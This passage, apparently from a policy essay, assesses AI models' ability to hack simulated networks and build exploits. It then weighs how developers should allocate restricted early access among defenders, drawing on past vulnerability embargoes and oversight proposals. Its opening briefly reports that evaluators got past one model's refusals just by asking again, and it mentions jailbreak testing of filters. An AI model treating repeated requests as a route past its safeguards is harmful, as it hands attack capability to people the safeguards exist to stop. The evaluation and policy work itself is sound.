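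Safeguards barely slowed the testers down. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but the institute got past this by asking again a few times. The models were also cheap to use. At list prices, one long attempt at the company network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

In July it was still unclear whether open models could match Mythos Preview's jump, but Kimi K3's results suggested that they would need a while. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 completed the company network test once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. On ExploitBench, the test with 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the best models became able to run arbitrary code in about 20 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

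Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did much better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compared the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger security measures. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that Kimi completed the attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. Kimi also completed a harder version once, while Mythos 5 came close. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, but their capabilities were clearly similar. Kimi refused no requests, and each successful attack cost about $42.

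The networks had no human defenders, so neither model has shown that it can break into a well-defended company. Breaking into a simulated network also takes different skills from writing a browser exploit, at which Kimi K3 was very weak in July. The December result is more worrying for a hospital with an old, badly configured network than for a bank with a round-the-clock security team.

On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months (between December 2026 and June 2027) and could release them without safeguards against misuse. Moonshot did this for network attacks about a month before that period began, but it is only one company, and Anthropic had said "many". In July, ENISA reported an expectation that open models might reach a similar level in nine to twelve months (spring or summer 2027), which was too cautious.

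The newest private models are still ahead. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete the institute's hardest network, but Martin reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have both completed it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects downloadable models to match today's best private models in 2027.

### Is there any sign of an effect on attacks?

A wave of attacks caused by the spread of these models would suggest that restriction had failed, but no public report appears to trace a major attack to a leaked or jailbroken Mythos model. ENISA cites industry research showing that attackers can begin exploiting a newly published flaw within 15 minutes and take a median of 72 minutes from first getting into a system to removing data. These figures cover attackers using all kinds of tools, so they don't show how much frontier models have contributed.

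Such an attack might be impossible to trace to a model anyway, because exploit code doesn't show which model wrote it, if any did. A developer that hosts a model can search its logs for matching requests, but it has no logs of how people use a model they have downloaded. Since November, investigators have therefore had less chance of linking an attack to the model behind it.

The general sale of GPT-5.5, a model nearly comparable to Mythos Preview, is only a rough test of what happens when such a model is widely available. GPT-5.5 was weaker at building exploits and OpenAI sold it with filters, so its release can't show what an unfiltered Mythos Preview would have done. Epoch AI reports that some sceptics still take the lack of a catastrophe after the launch as a sign that people worried too much about Mythos Preview.

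A case from October shows AI helping defenders. Security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, and reported two critical flaws. PHP's maintainers released fixes on 21 October (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*). Word had leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*. SC Media UK reported that attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers by 26 October, but there were no reports of mass exploitation.

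This was a success for AI-assisted defence, but it is weak evidence for restricting models. If the researchers used models that anyone could buy, attackers could have run the same search, and the defenders just did it first. Attackers could also study the fixes once they were public. Website owners may have escaped mass attacks because they patched quickly, because filters hindered attackers, or because five days was too short for such attacks to appear.

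### What comparison would show that restriction worked?

Prevented attacks can't be counted, so to measure the effect of restricted access, researchers would have to estimate what attackers could have done if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview in April with the safeguards it had then.

They could start with the flaws that Anthropic's partners found with Mythos Preview and fixed before November. They would give Kimi K3.1 Pro the old versions of the software and see which of these flaws it could find and exploit, then repeat the test with Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model when Project Glasswing began. Suppose that Kimi could exploit 300 of 1,000 flaws and Opus 180 of those 300. The other 120 would have become easier to attack in November, after the partners had fixed them. That number would be an upper limit on the benefit, because the partners might have found some of these flaws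 without Mythos Preview, and some users won't have installed the patches. Researchers could already try this with open-source flaws listed in Anthropic's public ledger.

Comparing organisations would be harder. Anthropic chose its first partners because their software was important, so they differ from later ones in size, budget and appeal to attackers. If it had admitted equally qualified applicants in random order, a lower rate of break-ins among those admitted early would have been good evidence that access helped.

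The coming months will provide another test. If lack of capability was holding attackers back, break-ins at small, weakly defended organisations should rise now that Kimi K3.1 Pro is available. But ENISA expects reported incidents to rise sharply anyway, because EU law now requires more organisations to report them. If break-ins don't rise, defenders may have used their time well, or attackers may never have needed such a model.

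### Useful time or marketing?

Supporters of the restriction can point to exploit-building, where Mythos Preview was furthest ahead. More than three months after its launch, the best downloadable model that UK AISI and CAISI had tested couldn't take full control in any of the 41 Chrome cases. Glasswing's partners had time to fix serious flaws, including many of the 271 in Firefox. The one well-documented leak was small, and nobody has linked it to an attack. Epoch AI concluded that the capabilities weren't just hype, and that with wide access, defenders would probably have had to patch much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks.

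OpenAI's Sam Altman called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. The charge has some basis, although Altman runs a competitor and OpenAI had restricted its own security model that same month. Anthropic got a lot of publicity from a model it wouldn't sell to the public, and it gained close relationships with banks and governments. The model's most quoted result, on Firefox exploits, came from a test without the browser's main protection. Some White House officials also believed Anthropic was short of computing power, which Anthropic denied. If they were right, holding the model back may have cost it little in lost sales.

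A company can profit from a justified restriction, so Anthropic's motives don't settle whether this one worked. The stronger objection is that it came too late. Outsiders had the model on the first day, GPT-5.5 was on general sale within weeks, and experts could already find many of the bugs with older models. Maintainers have patched only about 12% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported, so most were still open when Moonshot published its weights.

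The complaints that Mythos was hype and that it leaked too early are hard to reconcile, since a leak matters only if the model is dangerous. On the evidence so far, Anthropic exaggerated the model's lead in finding bugs but was right about exploits. The restriction probably delayed ordinary criminals by several months, but there is little reason to think it stopped a capable intelligence service.

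Defenders who got access earlier could use more of that delay. Glasswing's first partners had about seven months before Kimi K3.1 Pro became downloadable, and those admitted in June had five or six at most. ENISA had about two months. A security team that applied when Anthropic opened its programme in October had one or two months, including the wait for approval.

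## Who should get access first, and who should decide?

Developers should give the first places to the defenders who can prevent the most harm with them, and people outside the company should be able to check the choice. Need is easier to defend as a reason than nationality, government status or budget, but it is harder to measure. Each of these has supporters or already affects who gets a restricted model, and so does a fifth approach, which is to let anyone apply and admit those who pass verification. Five invented applicants show where the rules disagree:

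- an American cloud company with a large security team
- a European grid operator that supplies ten million people and has eight security engineers
- a volunteer who maintains a small open-source library used in billions of devices
- a government hospital network in a country that is not a US ally but that Anthropic's terms do not bar
- a university researcher who wants to test whether a restricted model's safeguards work

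### Harm prevented

Anthropic came closest to this rule in June, when it estimated that an attack on most Glasswing partners could affect more than 100 million people. Places were scarce and rivals were catching up, so it made sense for each place to protect as many people as possible.

*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) describes two ways to rank defenders for early access. A developer can rank them by how many customers they protect, starting with cloud and security companies, or by how much harm a successful attack on them would cause, starting with power, water and transport operators.

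Anthropic's figure measures how bad an attack would be, not how much access would help. Suppose an attack on the cloud company would affect 100 million people, and access lowers the chance of an attack this year from 0.5% to 0.4%. Access then protects 100,000 people on average. Suppose also that an attack on the grid would affect 10 million people, and access lowers the chance from 3% to 1%. Access then protects 200,000 people on average, so the grid should get it first, provided its eight engineers can fix what they find.

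Counting people also favours global software companies. No EU country has 100 million inhabitants, so a utility that serves only one of them couldn't reach that number. Anthropic did admit power and water organisations, and it didn't present the figure as a minimum. But it hasn't published the estimates, so a rejected utility can't tell whether it ranked too low or was never assessed.

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, provides some evidence on how the first partners used their access. The paper compared 13 Glasswing firms with 267 Chinese firms, which can't use any Anthropic model. Relative to the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms disclosed about 120% more flaws, or 36 extra per firm each month. They fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. But the Chinese firms are smaller and follow different disclosure rules. When Mosk compared the Glasswing firms with 26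 large non-Chinese firms instead, the increase was about 40% and much less certain.

Mosk also found that the share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds, but the number of exploited flaws didn't change. If a firm discloses twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number, the share halves. So the study is good evidence that capable firms found and fixed more flaws, but weaker evidence that access prevented attacks.

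A developer could still roughly rank applicants by how much harm their access would prevent. Regulators already classify some services as essential, and the developer could use that classification along with whether anyone else is likely to check the applicant's code and whether the applicant has the staff to fix it. The maintainer would rank high because the library is in so many devices. The researcher would rank low unless the developer also counted the harm that better safeguards could prevent.

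### Alliance membership

A restricted model would be useful to a hostile intelligence service, and a developer may not be able to tell a real foreign hospital from a front for such a service. Allied governments can warn each other about suspicious applicants and prosecute people who misuse the model. For these reasons, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) promises to extend access over time to "trusted democratic allies". The US government was stricter in June, when its list of approved Mythos 5 users included only American organisations.

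This rule would exclude the hospital network regardless of its patients' needs. In *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity*, Gorsky (2026) makes the case for countries in this position. No African government, operator or university was known to be in Glasswing, and no policy an African country adopted could change that. Once similar models spread, attackers would have them, while African defenders would have had no head start. Gorsky also estimates that Huawei built about 70% of Africa's 4G networks. Huawei maintains much of this equipment but can't use Mythos to check it, because Anthropic's terms exclude the company.

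Allies can't rely on the rule either. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warns that choosing a side doesn't guarantee access to the best models in a crisis, and the June cut-off made no exception for allies. Anthropic did not limit its own choices to allies. The countries reported in June included Switzerland and India, which have no defence treaty with the United States.

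Security concerns can justify denying direct model access to an organisation that a hostile government controls, but they are a weaker reason to refuse all help. A developer could run the model on the hospital network's software and return only the patches, or send the findings to the equipment makers. This results-only access would let the hospitals fix their systems without giving their government a tool for attacking others.

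### Open application with verification

In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the company was expanding its programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI didn't think it was "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". On this view, a company shouldn't have to judge whether an applicant's work is important enough if the applicant is honest and has a legitimate use for the model.

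But verification can only establish who qualifies. When more applicants qualify than the company has staff or computing power to serve, the company still has to rank them. OpenAI's action plan gives priority to the financial sector and to companies whose work protects thousands or millions of users, so OpenAI also uses a version of the harm-prevented rule.

The documents that AI developers ask for also favour organisations that already have them. The cloud company has certificates and background checks, but the maintainer may have only a passport and ten years of public code. Developers could accept other evidence that is just as hard to fake, such as an agreed change to the library's official repository, which would prove that the maintainer controls it. This would show more about who needs access than a general security certificate would.

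### Equal access for public authorities

Public authorities protect people who will never apply for access themselves. The authorities can warn a whole sector, and citizens can hold them to account more easily than they can a company. The European Systemic Risk Board called for EU access partly for these reasons. ABI Research noted that Glasswing largely left governments out.

But governments also attack computer systems. The NSA, an early user of Mythos Preview, is a spy agency as well as a defender. A rule that treated every state equally would give the model to agencies that hack hospitals, journalists or other governments. Limiting access to civilian cyber-defence agencies would reduce that risk, but in some countries these agencies answer to the intelligence services.

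It is also the wrong rule for much of the work, because public authorities don't own most of the software that needs fixing. A privately owned grid would have no priority even if a neighboring state-owned grid did, and the maintainer would have none either. The rule makes more sense for testing and early warnings. Every national authority could receive the same warning about a dangerous capability at the same time, even if only some could use the model.

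### Ability to pay

Price affects who can use a model after approval, though nobody in this dispute seems to propose selling places to the highest bidder. There is a reasonable argument for charging. Computing power is limited, a price discourages waste, and a company can set one without a committee. An organisation that expects to find many serious flaws should be willing to pay more.

That reasoning fails when someone else gets the benefit. A software maintainer might prevent an attack on a billion devices and earn nothing from it, so willingness to pay doesn't reflect what the work is worth. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt write in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models. Prices have fallen since Mythos Preview, but a large search is still expensive for a hospital or a volunteer.

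Free usage credits help people who can't pay for access. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for groups that help open-source maintainers, in addition to its credits for Glasswing partners, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders*. OpenAI committed $10 million in credits for teams with a record of fixing open-source or infrastructure software. But with these grants, the companies choose who gets the subsidy as well as who gets the model.

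### How the applicants fare

| Rule | Cloud company | Power grid | Maintainer | Hospital network | Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | Early | Early, if it can make the fixes | Early | Early, unless the risk of misuse is high | Late, unless safeguard research counts |
| Alliance membership | First | After American applicants | Depends on country | Excluded | Depends on country |
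| Open application | Early | Early, if it has the documents | Probably a lower tier | Possible, but slow to verify | Probably a lower tier |
| Equal public access | No priority | Priority only if publicly owned | No priority | Same as a European public hospital | Only through a public body |
| Ability to pay | First | Early | Last | Late | Late |

The cloud company does well under almost every rule, so outsiders can learn more about how a developer chose from where it placed the other four. Under a defensible order, applicants would be refused direct access only on specific evidence of risk. The rest would be ranked by how much harm their access would prevent, and their claims would be checked. Credits would cover those who can't pay. The grid and the maintainer would get access at about the same time as the cloud company. The hospital network would get results-only access, and the researcher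 would need a separate route.

### Do AI companies pick winners among security firms?

Restricted releases can give some firms an advantage over their competitors, although nobody appears to have measured the effect on sales. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had Mythos Preview about six months before competitors outside Glasswing could apply for a Mythos model. Axios reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, which suggests they expected to gain from it. ABI Research thinks giving the model to the largest firms was practical, because it helped them deal with the most damaging threats, but that it also strengthened their hold on the market.

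Anthropic has a commercial interest in who gets access. It sells Claude Security, and it decides which other security companies may build products with its best model. Amazon is a Glasswing partner and a large investor in Anthropic. This doesn't show that Anthropic chose anyone improperly, and Amazon's cloud would be near the top of any list based on reach. But a smaller competitor has no way to check whether Anthropic treated it fairly.

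A developer could reduce the problem by admitting security vendors in groups. If CrowdStrike qualifies because it protects many organisations, other vendors that protect a similar number should be allowed to start on the same date. This might delay the first vendor by a few weeks. The delay would be worth it for a product that gives its maker a lasting advantage, but not for an urgent repair to software that millions of people already use.

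### Small organisations and independent researchers

Many small organisations would gain little from direct access. Ee and Kraprayoon use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for hospitals, utilities and port authorities that run important systems with too few security staff. They want governments to pay for engineers who work inside these organisations and turn the models into usable tools. OpenAI similarly plans to reach small hospitals, school districts and water utilities through security companies and other intermediaries. Using intermediaries is sensible, but it brings more business to the vendors that developers have already chosen, so it works best if several vendors can offer the same service.

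Independent researchers are different because many could use the model themselves. Mosk followed 7,237 outside people and teams who had found flaws in 2024. After Glasswing began, researchers who had previously worked only on the partners' code reported, on average, 57% fewer flaws in it than those who had never worked on it. They also reported about two and a half times as many flaws in other vendors' code, and were no less likely to be active in a given month.

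Restriction therefore didn't drive these researchers out of the field, and it may have helped smaller vendors by sending more experts to look at their code. Mosk attributes the move to competition from the partners' internal teams. Another possible cause is that newcomers, some of whom may have been using public AI models, were also reporting many more flaws in the partners' code. The study doesn't show whether the established researchers earned as much as before.

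The developer may also dislike the academic safety researcher's results. A company can approve a tester who is likely to praise its safeguards and leave a critic waiting. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on downloadable models, proposes verified access for credentialed researchers when a model is scientifically useful but too dangerous to publish. That would help the university researcher but exclude a skilled independent researcher without credentials.

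Some researchers may not need the unfiltered model. To test whether filters resist jailbreaks, a researcher needs the public version, permission to attack it and assurance that their account won't be closed for doing so. Studying what the model can do without filters requires more access, which a university could provide on a supervised computer with no internet connection. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* offers a matrix for matching the type of access to its security risk, which is a better starting point than a single access tier for all researchers.

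### Does wider access raise the risk for everyone?

The risk of a leak grows with every new user, and the victims may be people who never had access. Developers therefore have a good reason not to admit everyone who asks. But the added risk has to be weighed against the attacks new users could prevent.

Suppose that admitting 1,000 more organisations raises the chance of a serious leak this year by two percentage points, and that such a leak would cause €1 billion of damage. The expected cost is €20 million, or €20,000 per organisation. Admitting them is worthwhile if access saves the average organisation more than that. If attackers can already download a model that would let them do 80% of the damage, the leak adds only €200 million, and the expected cost falls to €4,000 per organisation.

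These numbers are invented, but they show why the answer changes over time. After Moonshot published a model comparable to Mythos 5 in November, the risk of network attacks became a much weaker reason to keep Mythos 5 from a properly vetted grid operator. The case for restricting access remains stronger for newer models and for exploit-building. In June, Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced tools.

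The claim is also most convincing when developers apply the same standard to everyone. A contractor at a large company can leak a model too, as happened in April. A developer that turns away a four-person firm because of the risk of a leak should also ask whether each large partner needs access for all its staff.

### What went wrong with software embargoes

Software companies have long had to decide whom to warn first about a serious flaw. Whoever finds one often tells selected vendors under an embargo, an agreement to keep it secret until a set date. Linux distributors, which package the operating system for users, shared these warnings on a private mailing list called vendor-sec, so details of unfixed flaws collected in one place. In 2011 the list's administrator found that an intruder had been able to read the messages. After he announced this, the attacker broke in again and destroyed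 the system, and the list closed.

The best-known embargo covered Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in computer processors that could let one program read another's secrets. Researchers at Google reported them to Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017, and the companies planned to announce them on 9 January 2018. The largest cloud companies had time to prepare, but smaller ones, including Scaleway in France and Packet in the United States, found out when the public did and had to exchange information in a shared chat channel. OpenBSD's developers also got no warning, and their leader, Theo de Raadt, called this "selective disclosure".

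Intel later told Congress that it hadn't informed US cyber officials before the news broke either, because it had seen no sign of attacks. The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had told some customers early, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba. Intel had reasonably chosen people who could help with the repairs, but the result was hard to justify to those responsible for protecting the public.

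Secrecy also made the repairs harder. The Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman complained that Intel had told some distributors about the flaws but barred them from talking to one another, so they worked separately. Developers had to publish some of their changes to Linux before the deadline. Outsiders worked out what the changes were for, and the companies had to announce the flaws six days early. Some of the first patches made computers restart unexpectedly.

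The linux-distros list, which replaced vendor-sec, has clearer rules. Its published membership criteria include a public record of fixing security problems promptly, and applicants make their case on a public mailing list. Members have to help with the work, and no embargo may last more than 14 days. Attackers can read the rules too, but to join they still have to build the public record and find someone to vouch for them.

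A 14-day limit would be too short for a restricted model. An embargo keeps one flaw secret until a patch is ready, but people can keep using a model to find new flaws. The membership rules would be easier to apply to restricted models. In both Glasswing and the Meltdown embargo, a company privately chose partners it considered important, and most outsiders had to guess why those partners were chosen.

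### Who should apply the rule?

*Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) sets out the case for letting the developer decide. The developer knows most about the model's abilities and its own safety tests, and it can act before a dangerous capability spreads. This is a good argument for letting the company restrict a model quickly, but a less convincing one for letting it choose who gets access. Anthropic may know that a model can attack a power grid without knowing which substations in Poland are most exposed.

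Relying on the developer also means relying on its good intentions. An article in Just Security welcomes Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview but warns that a government had to depend on a company's goodwill instead of the law. The next company with such a model might sell early access to whoever pays most. ARI's *After Mythos* makes a similar point about release decisions and calls for independent oversight before deployment.

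The US government can see threats that companies can't. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want it to lead because it has classified intelligence and knows which systems federal agencies and infrastructure depend on. But its first duty is to Americans, and in April it worried about its own share of Anthropic's computing power. AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* describes the government's recent approach as an "ad hoc licensing regime". The June order showed the danger of this approach. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out that there was no published threshold, no way to contest the order and no independent review.

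An allied group of testing institutes would have more technical credibility. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that safety institutes test the models and regulators eventually decide whether to authorise them. The institutes could be very good at measuring when freely available models have caught up and a restriction has lost its purpose. They have less experience of deciding whether hospitals or software companies should get access first. UK AISI also depends on developers' consent for its own access, which could make it reluctant to overrule them. Countries outside the group would still have no say.

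An independent international body could give those countries a say. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) mentions an oversight committee modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but says current politics favour an arms race. A new treaty body would also arrive too late for any model that exists now. President Eisenhower proposed the atomic agency in 1953 and it began work in 1957, whereas Anthropic expected rivals to catch up within a year.

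A small review panel could start much sooner, because the companies could agree to it by contract. It might include people from open-source foundations, national cyber-defence agencies and countries outside the usual alliances. Each company would still vet applicants and run the accounts, testing institutes would measure capabilities, and governments would pass on warnings. The panel would check whether each company followed its own criteria. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) makes the general case for several partly independent centres that watch one another. Sharing the work is slower and messier than leaving it to one organisation, but no participant has both the knowledge and the neutrality to do all of it.

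A panel funded by the companies could become too friendly to them. It would help to give members fixed terms, draw funding from several developers, and require companies to explain publicly why they reject the panel's advice. Only a law could force a company to accept a decision it strongly opposed, or the US government to give reasons for an order.

### Which reforms are worth the cost?

Developers should start by publishing their selection criteria, because doing so takes little effort. Anthropic already publishes its tier requirements, but not how it chose Glasswing members or how it ranks qualified applicants when capacity is short. Publishing this would help the European grid operator decide whether to apply and what to improve. A front company could also use the information to prepare a better application, so developers should keep their methods for detecting fraud secret.

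If a company gave reasons for refusing access, honest applicants wouldn't have to guess what went wrong, but a spy could learn which lie had failed. The company can limit this risk by naming only a category, such as identity, account security, need or lack of capacity. If a refusal is based on secret intelligence, a reviewer with security clearance could see the file.

A public register would let outsiders look for patterns in these decisions. *Who Can Say No?* proposes registers that disclose information about governance but not capabilities. Publishing a full list of names for restricted models would be risky, because attackers could see which hospitals lacked access. Numbers by country, sector, size and waiting time would be enough to show, for instance, whether European utilities waited three times as long as American ones.

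Conflict-of-interest rules are also easy to adopt. Staff who sell Claude Security shouldn't decide on applications from makers of competing scanners, and Anthropic could publish how many early places went to its investors and suppliers. Separate reviewers might delay some decisions by a few days, but they would protect Anthropic from accusations of favoritism that it now has no good way to disprove.

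An appeal process would weaken security more than one might expect. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 100 of them malicious. A first review that refuses 10% of the honest applicants and 90% of the malicious ones would turn away 990 honest applicants and 90 malicious ones. If an appeal then admits half of those honest applicants and a tenth of the malicious ones, the programme gains 495 honest users, an increase of about 6%, but the number of malicious users rises from 10 to 19.

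The figures are invented, and a more careful second review would get better results. They suggest that an appeal should require new evidence rather than offer a second try, and that successful applicants could start at a lower tier. Quick appeals are easier to justify for existing users who lose access, because the company already knows who they are.

Fixed end dates on exclusive access would stop a head start from becoming a permanent advantage. A developer might give its first partners three months, then have to open applications to everyone who meets the same criteria. The date could arrive before the safeguards are ready, or while the partners still need to fix serious flaws, so the developer should be able to extend it if it publishes its reasons and an outside body agrees. When the date arrives, the partners should lose their exclusivity, but the developer should not be forced to release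 the model to the public.

Guarantees of continued service would let a grid operator plan its security work around a model. A contract could promise 90 days' notice before the developer withdraws a version, with exceptions for suspected misuse or a dangerous flaw, but it couldn't override a government order. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the US government to negotiate agreements that secure access for American agencies and infrastructure operators as models improve. European buyers should ask for the same guarantee, because if the United States alone has one, other users will get only the capacity left over in a shortage.

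Maintainers and researchers do badly when they have to compete with large companies for access, so reserved places would help them. A developer could set aside 5% of a programme's computing capacity for them and let open-source foundations and research funders choose the recipients. Other defenders would wait slightly longer. Individuals may also have weaker account security than a bank, but running the work on supervised computers would reduce that risk. Maintainers would also need money for the time it takes to fix what they find.
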